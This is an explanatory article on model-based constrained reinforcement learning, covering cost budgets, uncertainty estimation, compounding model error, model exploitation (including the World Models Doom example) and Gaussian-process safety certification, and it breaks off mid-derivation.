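# Model-based and uncertainty-aware constrained reinforcement learning

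## What is model-based constrained reinforcement learning, and why does uncertainty matter in it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over an episode, a run of limited length after which the environment resets. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which marks unsafe behaviour, and sets a limit on it. In model-based constrained reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses these predictions to test actions before taking them in the real environment. Some predictions are wrong, and an agent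 that relies on them can exceed the cost limit even when it calculates that it will stay well below it.

### The cost budget

Most of the field works with the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode, and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

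Here d is the cost budget, which a person chooses. Some versions discount later steps, and some have several costs, each with its own budget.

Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer could subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave two reasons against this. First, nobody can know before training what size of penalty will produce the desired degree of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not keep the agent safe during training, even if the final policy avoids every hazard. Critics of constraints reply that someone still has to write the cost function and may write it badly. Ray and colleagues agreed that someone must specify the cost function, but thought that people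 could teach one to an agent by the same methods as a reward. They also conjectured that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" would transfer between tasks more easily than a reward.

A budget on expected cost limits only an average. If the budget d is 1, a policy that incurs no cost in 99 of every 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other satisfies the constraint, because its expected cost is 1. That may be acceptable for wear on a gearbox, but people want more from a car, which must not collide at any moment, or from a robot holding a glass, which may let go only above a stable surface. The car and robot examples come from *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), which surveys methods for constraints that require the cost at every step of every trajectory to stay at or below a limit. These are called state-wise constraints. Frauenknecht, Kesper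 and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, object that a limit on expected cost encourages safe behaviour without enforcing it. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that the average is also taken over starting states, so a policy can meet its budget and still be unsafe from some of them.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. One of them, the joint chance constraint, limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode. A limit on expected cost can enforce this constraint. If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of them, so a budget of 0.01 keeps the probability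 at 1% or less. However, keeping the probability at 1% or less does not guarantee that the expected cost stays within 0.01. A policy that spends 50 steps in unsafe states in one episode out of 100, and none in the others, meets the 1% limit but has an expected cost of 0.5, fifty times the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the argument to discounted totals, where the probability can exceed its limit by an amount that shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

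### Safety at the end of training and safety during it

A constraint may apply only to the final policy or to every policy the agent uses during training. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test tasks, illustrated the second requirement with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) writes this requirement as J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n, where π_n is the policy used in that episode and J_c(π_n) is its cost under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know.

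This is much harder, and researchers often settle for less. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), for instance, by default limits only the cost of a whole trajectory, and only at deployment. Zhao and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety during training and exploration. Methods designed to be safe only after training has converged mostly use soft penalties, which leave the agent free to explore and learn efficiently. Methods designed to be safe throughout training restrict the agent to behaviour it can verify as safe, so it explores less. A fair comparison has to count accidents during training, which is why Ray and colleagues proposed reporting the average cost over all of training alongside the final policy's results.

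An agent that must be safe from its first episode needs some prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues observe that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about the unknown dynamics. They therefore assume a rough initial model, from a simulator or recorded data, and at least one policy that stays within budget, with some margin, under all the dynamics the model allows.

### What a model adds

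A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its first benefit is to reduce the number of real trials an agent needs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) tested a model-based method called PETS on half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two widely used algorithms that learn without a model. These tests had no safety constraint, but fewer real trials also give an agent fewer chances to do damage.

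The other benefit is that the agent can encounter harm in simulation first. It runs a policy inside the model to generate rollouts, which are sequences of states and actions, and a crash there does no damage. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent tries unsafe behaviour in such rollouts, but on the real system it switches to a cautious backup policy as soon as the predicted cost threatens to exceed the budget. It was trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a group of tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. Over five repetitions, the agent learned to earn roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and kept to its constraint throughout, though the experiment covered only one small car and one task.

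Nearly all these methods share a loop, which *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) presents as a general algorithm. The agent runs its policy on the real system and records each transition (the state, the action and the next state). It fits the model to all the transitions so far, plans with the model, and acts on the plan, which supplies new data. PETS begins with one trial of random actions. Random actions would be too dangerous for a real car near a wall, so a constrained agent has to begin with data from a cautious controller.

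Planning takes two forms. In online action search, which PETS uses, the agent samples many candidate action sequences at every time step. For each candidate, it copies the current state 20 times, runs each copy through the model by randomly sampling each next state from the model's predictions, and averages the resulting rewards. It then samples new candidates close to the best ones and repeats the process. It applies the first action of the best sequence, observes the new state, and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control (MPC). *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) builds a safety method directly on MPC.

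The other form, often called "Dyna-style" learning, trains a policy on model rollouts. The agent does the heavy computation between episodes and only looks up the policy's action during an episode. Online search must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which leaves less than 17 milliseconds for each at 60 decisions a second. The two forms can also be combined. Frauenknecht and colleagues train a policy on rollouts and check its actions with a short search in the same model.

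### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, and more data does not remove it. On a road with scattered wet patches, for example, stopping distances vary from one stop to the next, even for a driver who has stopped there a thousand times. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as relevant data is collected. A driver who has never braked hard in a particular car does not know how strong its brakes are, but a few hard stops would reveal it.

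The distinction matters for safety because J_c correctly averages over aleatoric randomness, but averaging over epistemic uncertainty as well is dangerous. Suppose that five models fit the data equally well, and that a policy is harmless under four of them but crashes every time under the fifth. Averaged over the models, the chance of a crash is 20%. But the real system follows only one set of dynamics, and if the fifth model is the true one, the car crashes in every episode. Curi and colleagues note that practical algorithms average over both kinds of uncertainty when they choose a policy.

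An agent therefore needs an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty by itself, and two tools for this dominate. The older is the Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a mean and a standard deviation at every input. Its user chooses a kernel k(z, z′), a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs z and z′ go together. In a dynamics model an input is a state paired with an action, and each coordinate of the next state gets its own GP. After the agent has observed outputs y, the posterior (the estimate given the data) is as follows, for a GP whose mean was zero before any data:

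mean: μ(z) = **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

variance: σ²(z) = k(z, z) − **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹**k**

Here **k** lists the kernel values between z and the observed inputs, K is the matrix of kernel values among those inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The noise variance s² represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the standard deviation σ represents epistemic uncertainty. With k(z, z) = 1, s² = 0.1 and a single observation, the variance at the observed input drops from 1 to about 0.09. At an input whose kernel value with the observed one is only 0.1, the variance drops only to 0.99. The agent's epistemic uncertainty therefore falls mainly near inputs it has observed. The variance formula does not include the outputs y, so for a fixed kernel, surprising observations do not widen the error bars.

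GPs learn from little data, but they require a lot of computation as data accumulates, and common kernels suit smooth functions better than the abrupt changes when a robot touches something. In tests by Chua and colleagues, a GP method did slightly better than PETS at balancing a pole on a cart, but it was too slow to run on the three larger tasks.

PETS introduced the newer tool, the probabilistic ensemble, to this field. The ensemble consists of several neural networks, five in PETS, each trained on its own random resample of the data and each predicting a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variances estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement among the means estimates epistemic uncertainty, and many later methods use the standard deviation of the means as their σ. Probabilistic ensembles gave the best results on every task except cart-pole, and single networks without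 uncertainty estimates gave the worst. Chua and colleagues also warned that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, which is where a safety method most depends on the estimate.

### The plausible set, and a car that has to stop

With a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every state s and action a, one can define the plausible set, all dynamics that lie within the model's error bars:

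all functions g with |g(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a) for every s and a

The multiplier β sets how many standard deviations wide the error bars are, and GP theory gives a formula for it. Curi and colleagues call a model calibrated if, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within these bars for all states and actions and in all rounds of learning at once. This is much stricter than the usual sense, in which a 95% error bar may miss 5% of the time. GPs meet the stricter requirement if the true function is not too complex relative to the kernel. Curi and colleagues write that neural networks are "not calibrated in general".

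Pessimism means judging a policy by the highest cost it would have under any dynamics in the plausible set. If that cost is within the budget d and the set contains the true dynamics, the policy's cost in the real environment is also within d. The guarantees in this field rest on this argument, whatever method an agent uses to find or bound the worst case.

For example, an agent driving a car at v = 20 m/s towards a wall must decide how far from the wall to start braking. With a constant deceleration a, the car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Suppose the five networks of an ensemble predict decelerations of 4.25, 4.75, 5, 5.25 and 5.75 m/s². Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so with β = 2 the plausible set runs from 4 to 6 m/s².

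An agent that plans with the mean braking estimate, 5 m/s², starts to brake 40 m from the wall. If the brakes actually deliver 4.2 m/s², the car needs 47.6 m to stop and hits the wall at 8 m/s. A pessimistic agent plans for the lower end of the error bar, 4 m/s², and starts to brake at 50 m. With the same brakes, it stops 2.4 m short of the wall. If the brakes had delivered 5 m/s², its caution would have made it stop 10 m earlier than necessary.

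Now suppose the true value is 3.5. The car needs 57.1 m to stop, so the pessimistic agent, which brakes at 50 m, also crashes, at about 7 m/s. It correctly found the worst case in its plausible set, but the true value lay outside that set. A β of 3 would have extended the bar down to 3.5 and moved the braking point back to 57.1 m, just far enough, but the agent cannot tell from the five predictions alone that it should use 3 rather than 2. It also can't just choose a huge β to be safe, because at β = 10 the lower end of the bar is zero and no distance from the wall is long enough.

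## Why does a policy that is safe in the learned model break constraints in the real system?

The car that planned with a braking estimate of 5 m/s² hit the wall because one number in its model was wrong. A policy that runs for a whole episode depends on hundreds or thousands of predictions. Each prediction starts from the state the last one produced, so errors build up, an effect called compounding error. The agent also searches its model for the best behaviour and tends to find behaviour that looks good because the model is wrong about it, which is called model exploitation. Either effect can put the real cost well over the budget when the predicted cost is well under it, and each makes the other worse.

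### Compounding error

Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within a small total variation distance e of the true one, meaning that the probabilities the two distributions give to any event differ by at most e. The cost at each step lies between 0 and C_max, and a cost t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. How far can the policy's predicted cost Ĵ_c(π) be from its real cost J_c(π)?

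Imagine running the policy in the real system and in the model side by side, from the same starting state. If the two distributions are within e of each other, one can pair up the random draws so that both runs land in the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. While the runs coincide, they incur the same cost. The chance that they have separated by step t is at most t·e, and after that their costs differ by at most C_max at each step. The expected costs at step t therefore differ by at most C_max·t·e. Adding this up over all steps, with discounting, gives the simulation lemma, here written for costs:

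|Ĵ_c(π) − J_c(π)| ≤ Σ γᵗ · t · e · C_max = γ · C_max · e / (1 − γ)²

Small errors can make the predicted cost very inaccurate because 1 − γ is squared in the denominator. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other from how long each error's effects last. With γ = 0.99, C_max = 1 and e = 0.001, the predicted cost can be off by 9.9.

Many experiments in this field use a cost budget of 25. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses this budget for each episode of 1,000 steps. The budget is an undiscounted sum, so it is not directly comparable with the possible error of 9.9, which is discounted. Spread evenly over the episode, a cost of 25 has a discounted total of about 2.5, and the possible error is about four times that. Without discounting, the same argument gives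 a possible error of about 500 over 1,000 steps. Reducing it to 25 would require a one-step error of about 0.00005, or one step in 20,000.

A simple example comes close to this worst-case bound, though such bounds are often loose. At every step, a robot has a 1-in-1,000 chance of slipping into a ditch, where it stays and incurs a cost of 1 per step. A model that omits only the slip has transition probabilities within 0.001 of the true ones everywhere, but it predicts zero cost. The real discounted cost is 9.0, and the robot spends an average of 368 steps of a 1,000-step episode in the ditch. If it could climb out after ten steps, the average would fall to about ten steps, well within a budget of 25. The damage from a small model error therefore depends largely on whether the system can recover.

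Total variation is a harsh measure for many robots. If a model places a car one millimetre from where it will really be, and neither the model nor the car has any randomness, the two distributions do not overlap at all. Their distance is 1 and the lemma is useless. For such systems it makes more sense to measure the error as a length. Let e now be the largest distance between the predicted next state and the true one, and let L be the largest factor by which the real system, under the policy, can stretch the gap between two nearby states in one step. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. At each step the old gap grows by at most a factor of L and the model adds a new error of at most e, so after H steps the gap is at most:

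e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1 the sum is e·H. With an error of 1 cm per step and 50 steps, the prediction can be off by 0.5 m when L is 1, and by 11.6 m when L is 1.1. When L is 0.9, it is never off by more than 10 cm, for any rollout length. A pole balanced on a cart has L above 1 if nothing corrects it, because a small lean turns into a larger one. A controller that keeps steering a car back to the middle of its lane can bring L below 1. If the car has 30 cm to spare on each side, the possible error in its predicted position stays within that margin for 30 steps at L = 1 but for only 14 at L = 1.1.

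These figures assume that every error pushes in the same direction. If the errors at L = 1 were independent and equally likely to go left or right, the typical drift after 50 steps would be about 7 cm instead of 50 cm. A more serious problem is that the figures assume e holds at every state the rollout visits, including those it reaches only because of earlier errors. A rollout that has drifted half a metre may be in a state the recorded data doesn't cover, where the next prediction can be wrong by far more than a centimetre.

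### Model exploitation

Compounding error would occur even if the agent simulated a single fixed policy. Agents compare many policies and keep the best, which also introduces a bias.

The car again approaches a wall at 20 m/s, but now it can choose among ten lanes. Its true braking rate is 4.5 m/s² in every lane. The model estimates the rate separately for each lane, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The planner picks the lane with the highest estimate. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages about 5.27 m/s². At that rate the car would stop in about 38 m, so the planner starts braking at that distance from the wall. The car actually needs 44.4 m, and it hits the wall at about 7.6 m/s.

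Each lane's estimate is unbiased, so an engineer who tested the model on randomly chosen lanes would find it right on average. The bias comes from picking the maximum, and it grows with the amount of search, so a better optimiser makes the crash worse. With 100 lanes, the highest estimate averages 5.75 m/s², the predicted stopping distance is under 35 m, and the car hits the wall at more than 9 m/s.

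Selection also makes error bars unreliable. For one lane chosen in advance, the estimate has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations too high. For the best of ten lanes the chance is 21%, and for the best of a hundred it is 90%. The safety theorems require error bars that hold for all states and actions at once because optimization steers the agent toward the states and actions where they fail.

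The search also leads the planner towards behaviour that the model predicts least accurately. Suppose nine of the ten lanes are familiar, with errors of about 0.1 m/s², and the car has hardly driven on the tenth, where the error is about 1 m/s². An unbiased choice would pick the unfamiliar lane 10% of the time. The planner picks it about 44% of the time, and when it does, the estimate for that lane is too high by about 0.9 m/s² on average. The optimiser therefore favours behaviour outside the data, where one-step errors are large, and the rollout then carries those errors forward.

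A cost budget offers no protection against the learned model's errors if the agent uses the same model to check the budget. Suppose 20 candidate policies each have a true cost of 30 per episode, over a budget of 25, and the model's cost estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. Each policy has a 16% chance of passing the check, and the chance that at least one passes is 97%. If unsafe policies also earn more reward than safe ones, as driving fast usually does, the agent will choose one that passed. Overestimating cost doesn't cause violations, but it can make the agent reject a safe policy and possibly never find out that it was safe.

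In practice, similar policies share most of their errors, so the 20 policies in this calculation amount to fewer than 20 independent ones. But training searches much more widely than a comparison of 20 candidates, because it adjusts thousands of network parameters over many thousands of updates.

### An agent that stopped the fireballs

The best-known demonstration is David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). In its task, taken from the video game Doom, monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 episodes counts as solving the task. Death is the only thing to avoid, so the score effectively measures safety.

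Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One neural network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to use the action and the history so far to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then used an evolutionary search to train a controller with only 1,088 parameters to survive longer in this learned game. The controller played the real game only after this training.

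In early runs, the controller found a way to move that kept the monsters in the learned game from firing at all during some episodes. When a fireball started to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. These tricks don't work in Doom. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) puts it in a retelling, the agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a later version of the work, explains that such a policy usually fails in the real game because it visits states far from the training data. The controller also had access to the predictive network's internal memory, which gave it more to manipulate than a player sees.

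They then varied a setting called temperature, which controls how random the learned game is, and compared the scores:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210, so at the two lowest temperatures the model predicted almost perfect survival for controllers that did slightly worse than random in the real game. At 0.10, the learned game had so little randomness that monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The controller failed because it never learned to dodge, not really because it had found clever tricks.

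More randomness made the tricks unreliable and brought the fireballs back. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the learned one, and beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820. At 1.30, the learned game became too hard and the average score in the real game fell, but the standard deviation also fell, from 556 to 139. Ha and Schmidhuber interpret this as a less risky strategy, which someone who cares about the worst episodes might prefer.

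The results in the right-hand column come from playing the real game, so the only way to learn that a temperature of 1.15 works and 0.10 does not is to let the bad controllers fail there. This makes tuning the temperature a problem as a safety method, although the failures are harmless in Doom. Another problem is that the added noise is equally strong in states with thousands of recorded examples and in states with none.

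In the same year, *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (ME-TRPO), by Thanard Kurutach and colleagues, reported the problem in simulated robots. A policy trained against a single neural network learns to exploit the regions where that network has too little data. ME-TRPO instead trains an ensemble and draws a network at random for each step of a rollout, so the policy no longer benefits from exploiting an error in only one of them. It also tests the policy on each network separately, and collects new real data once the policy has stopped improving on enough of them. The policy can still exploit errors that all the networks share.

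### Using the model less

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes model exploitation as a gap C between the return a policy earns in the model and the return it earns in reality. Like the simulation lemma, the paper's bound on C sums the one-step errors before each time step, then sums over time steps. For costs, the corresponding statement is J_c(π) ≤ Ĵ_c(π) + C. The bound depends on the rollout length and the largest one-step error in the region where the agent uses the model, so the agent can reduce it by shortening its rollouts or using the model only where it is accurate.

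Michael Janner and colleagues took the first route in 2019 with Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO). MBPO starts each rollout from a state that the agent visited in the real system, runs the model for a few steps instead of a whole episode, and trains the policy on the result. Two hundred five-step rollouts supply as much simulated experience as one 1,000-step rollout. With a one-step error of 0.001, a five-step rollout has at most a 0.5% chance of leaving the true path, while the chance for a 1,000-step rollout can reach 63%.

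Short rollouts can end before harm occurs, however. At 60 decisions per second, a car traveling at 20 m/s moves less than 2 m in five steps, but it needs more than 40 m to stop. By the time a crash appears in such a rollout, the car can no longer avoid it. The agent therefore needs a separate network, a cost value function, to estimate the total cost beyond the end of the rollout.

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) compared planners with and without an estimate of long-run cost on simulated robots. The planner without it added up the predicted costs over a short horizon and rejected any plan above a limit. It could notice hazards too late, and it stayed safe only with extremely small limits, which reduced its reward. They calculate that with a three-step horizon, a limit of 1 per plan could allow about 70 violations in a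 200-step episode. The planner with the long-run estimate was too restrictive early in training. The policy was still unsafe, so the estimated costs were high, and the limit blocked most exploration until they fell. The estimate can also be biased, and it shifts whenever the policy changes, so shortening the rollouts moves part of the error from the dynamics model into the value function.

The SPOWL agent uses a planned action only if its value functions rate that action at least as good as the policy's on both reward and cost, and otherwise follows the policy. Over 60% of its actions came from planning, and switching between the two did better than using either alone. But the value functions are learned too, so they can be wrong in the same places as the model.

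The other route is to stop a rollout when it enters a region where the model may be wrong. Measuring the error directly requires the true dynamics, so Frauenknecht and colleagues use ensemble disagreement as a substitute. Their 2024 method stops any rollout that leaves the "certain area", the states and actions where epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold. Small errors can still accumulate inside that area, so Infoprop, from 2025, adds a second rule for those and a better way to generate the rollouts.

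The five braking estimates from the earlier example, with their mean of 5 m/s² and disagreement of 0.5, show how Infoprop works. Suppose each network also predicts random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. A standard rollout picks a network at random and then draws from its distribution, so the simulated braking has a standard deviation of 0.71, although the predicted random variation in the brakes is only 0.5. Over many steps, such rollouts make the system look far more random than it is.

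Infoprop first merges the five predictions into one, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise. It then computes the share of the total variance that is real randomness:

K = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5

Infoprop draws a value from the ensemble as before, but multiplies its distance from the merged mean by K. It then adds back random variation with variance (1 − K) × 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.35. On average, the simulated braking now has the correct standard deviation of 0.5. The amount of variation added back also measures how ambiguous the step was. If the networks had disagreed by only 0.1, K would be 0.96 and the added standard deviation about 0.10. If they had disagreed by 2, K would be 0.06 and the added standard deviation 0.49, nearly all of the noise. Infoprop converts this quantity into an entropy, a standard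 measure of missing information, and ends the rollout when the entropy of a single step exceeds one threshold or the running total exceeds another.

With these rules, an agent can plan over much longer horizons than with earlier methods. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that a small unicycle robot trained with Infoprop rollouts raced substantially better than a conventional predictive controller after 11 minutes of real driving. That result measures racing performance, not how often the robot fell along the way.

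Safety also depends on what the agent assumes about the part of a rollout that it cuts off. If it assumes no further cost, a policy can lower its predicted cost by heading into regions where the model is uncertain. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by treating entry into these regions as a failure. When training the safety filter, which corrects the agent's actions, it gives a reward of 1 for each simulated step that is both safe and certain. A step that is unsafe or uncertain gets −1/(1 − γ), the lowest possible return, and ends the rollout.

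Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a pole-balancing cart that had to reach a goal and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, with ten repetitions. It had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of the three comparison methods. One of these, Infoprop-Dyna, uses Infoprop rollouts without any safety mechanism. It earned the most reward but failed far more often than Dyna-SAuR, so accurate rollouts do not make an agent safe if nothing in its objective discourages failure. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from avoiding uncertain regions, because Infoprop-Dyna lacks the whole filter. In the cart experiments, the researchers removed three other parts of the design one at a time, but not the certainty requirement. They state that safety in the model carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout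 the region treated as certain.

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the certainty requirement in predictive safety filters, which search the model for a sequence of actions that keeps the system safe. This search is also an optimisation, so it can settle on a sequence that looks safe only because the model is wrong. An earlier ensemble-based filter, XMPSC, did not prevent this. The new filter accepts only sequences that stay in the certain area, and it caused fewer violations than XMPSC in three simulated tasks over eight repetitions. The improvement was larger on the cart-pole and on a drone with 12 state variables than on a pendulum with two. Frauenknecht and colleagues think this is probably because exploitation of model errors gets worse in higher dimensions. That is plausible, because more dimensions leave more room away from the data, but the two filters also calculate future uncertainty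 differently, and the comparison covers only three tasks.

All these rules treat disagreement as a sign of error, so they miss any error the networks share. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls one source of such errors model inadequacy. If the model cannot represent the true dynamics, even the best-fitting version makes bad predictions, and more data will not help. Suppose brakes weaken as they heat up, but the model has no input for temperature. With enough data, all five networks will agree on the average braking force, which is too high for hot brakes on a long descent.

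*Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial remedy. A network that predicts its own variance can signal errors of this kind, because scatter it cannot explain raises the variance it predicts. The paper recommends combining this signal with measures of epistemic uncertainty. Infoprop, however, treats the predicted variance as randomness in the system itself. It would therefore simulate the weakness of hot brakes as independent noise at each step, although hot brakes stay weak for the whole descent.

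### Why costs are hard to learn

So far we have assumed that the cost function is correct. In many tasks the agent must learn that too, from much scarcer data. It can learn something about the dynamics from every step, but it sees examples of harm only in unsafe steps, and a cautious agent takes few of those.

As and colleagues met this problem with their agent, LAMBDA, which predicts from camera images whether a step is unsafe. The agent encountered fewer unsafe states as training went on, so its data became less balanced. On one navigation task, the final policy incurred a cost of 11.2 per 1,000 steps. A predictor that labeled every step safe would be about 99% accurate on such data. As and colleagues therefore gave unsafe examples more weight in training, although this cannot make up for accidents missing from the data.

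In the example of the robot and the ditch, the agent may get little warning. If its data contain 1,000 steps on that ground, there is a 37% chance that they include no slips. In that case, every network in an ensemble would learn that the ground is safe, even if each were trained on a different resample, because no resample can contain an event that is missing from the original data. Their predictions agree, the error bars are narrow, and the worst case in the plausible set has a cost of zero. A wrong estimate of friction shows up within a few steps, because the car is not quite where the model predicted, but a missing hazard produces no such discrepancy until the accident.

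Latyshev and colleagues saw signs of both problems in their training curves for reward and cost, though they did not measure the cost predictor's error separately. Where safe transitions greatly outnumbered unsafe ones, planning agents appeared to learn about costs more slowly, and the short-horizon planner's early cost predictions appeared too optimistic. Their results also show that agents gather unsafe examples by violating constraints during training. On the simplest navigation task, SPOWL's final policy had a cost of 1.5 per episode, but its cost during training averaged 0.0133 per step over 5 million steps, or about 66,500 in total. A version of the same planner that ignored costs accumulated about 257,500.

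Estimation methods that work for rewards can be dangerous for costs. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep several value estimates and use the smallest, because the search for high reward favours overestimates. SPOWL does this for reward, taking the smaller of two estimates drawn from five. When Latyshev and colleagues tried the minimum for costs, the agent underestimated harm and violated its constraints dangerously often. The maximum led to overestimates and worse solutions, so they used the average. However, the average is not biased towards safety, so it does not offset the search's tendency to select actions whose costs are underestimated.

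Designers can avoid much of this by writing the cost function themselves. Eisele and colleagues give their agent the definition of a failure, so it only has to learn the dynamics. As and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge of which states are costly could let an agent learn to satisfy its constraints from simulated experience alone. This works when a person can define the hazard in terms of quantities the model predicts, such as the angle of a pole, but it is much harder when the agent has to recognise the hazard in an image.

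A known cost function also lets the agent learn from simulated failures. Dyna-SAuR starts a share of its rollouts from states in earlier simulated runs that ended in failure, so its safety filter trains on far more failures than occurred in the real system. When Eisele and colleagues started all rollouts from ordinary initial states instead, real failures increased. But simulation can only add failures that the dynamics model can produce. If the robot never slips into the ditch in the recorded data, it will not slip in simulation either, however many rollouts the agent runs.

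## How do Gaussian processes certify a set of safe states and actions?

A Gaussian process lets an agent prove that states and actions are safe, provided that the process's error bars contain the unknown function everywhere. The agent certifies states and actions by checking that they are safe even in the worst case within those bars. Stopping rollouts where an ensemble disagrees makes violations rarer, but it does not guarantee that the states the agent visits are safe.

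### From one error bar to all of them

A GP's standard deviation σ(x) describes the uncertainty at a single input x. If the unknown function f were a random draw from the GP, its value at a given x would lie within 2σ(x) of the mean μ(x) about 95% of the time. But a safety algorithm needs f to stay within the error bars at every input and after every observation. As in the example of the ten lanes, the chance that at least one bar fails grows with the number of bars. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) also explains that the true function is fixed and only the data are random, so the GP's probabilities do not directly apply to it.

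Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, derived a multiplier β that deals with both problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all inputs x and all rounds t at once:

|f(x) − μ_{t−1}(x)| ≤ β_t σ_{t−1}(x), with β_t = B + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The user has to supply B, an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f. This norm measures how complex f is relative to the kernel, and it is large for functions that are tall or vary rapidly. R is the scale of the measurement noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The information gain γ_{t−1} is the most the agent could learn about f from t − 1 noisy observations by choosing where to take them. For the common squared-exponential kernel, it grows only as a power of the logarithm of t. The probability that any bar fails at any time is δ.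 Reducing δ widens the bars only modestly, because cutting it from 5% to 0.1% raises ln(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 6.9.

One multiplier can cover every input because the error has two parts, each at most σ(x) times a number that does not depend on x. The GP's mean at x is a weighted sum of the observations. The first part of the error is the difference between f(x) and the same weighted sum of the function's true values at the observed inputs, and it is at most B·σ(x). The second part comes from noise in the observations, and it is at most σ(x) times a suitable measure of the overall noise so far. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved that this measure stays below the square-root term in all rounds with probability 1 − δ, which bounds the error at every input.

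### A certified interval around one observation

Suppose f(x) is a safety score that must be at least 0. The kernel is squared-exponential with length 1 and variance 1, so k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), and the noise variance is 0.01. The agent has made one observation, a score of 1 at x = 0. Writing k for exp(−x²/2), the GP formulas become:

μ(x) = k/1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k²/1.01

The agent can certify x if μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0. At x = 0 the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation 0.10. Farther out the mean falls and the standard deviation rises, until the lower end of the bar reaches the threshold:

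| β | Certified interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.82 to 0.82 |
| 2 | −0.46 to 0.46 |
| 3 | −0.31 to 0.31 |

At β = 10 the agent cannot certify even x = 0, where it measured a score ten noise standard deviations above the threshold.

How large does β have to be here? Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem does not quite fit the example, because it requires a noise variance slightly above 1 in the GP formulas, whatever the real noise is. Fiedler and colleagues describe a version that allows smaller values, and that replaces the information gain with a quantity the agent can compute from its data. For a noise variance s² below 1 it is:

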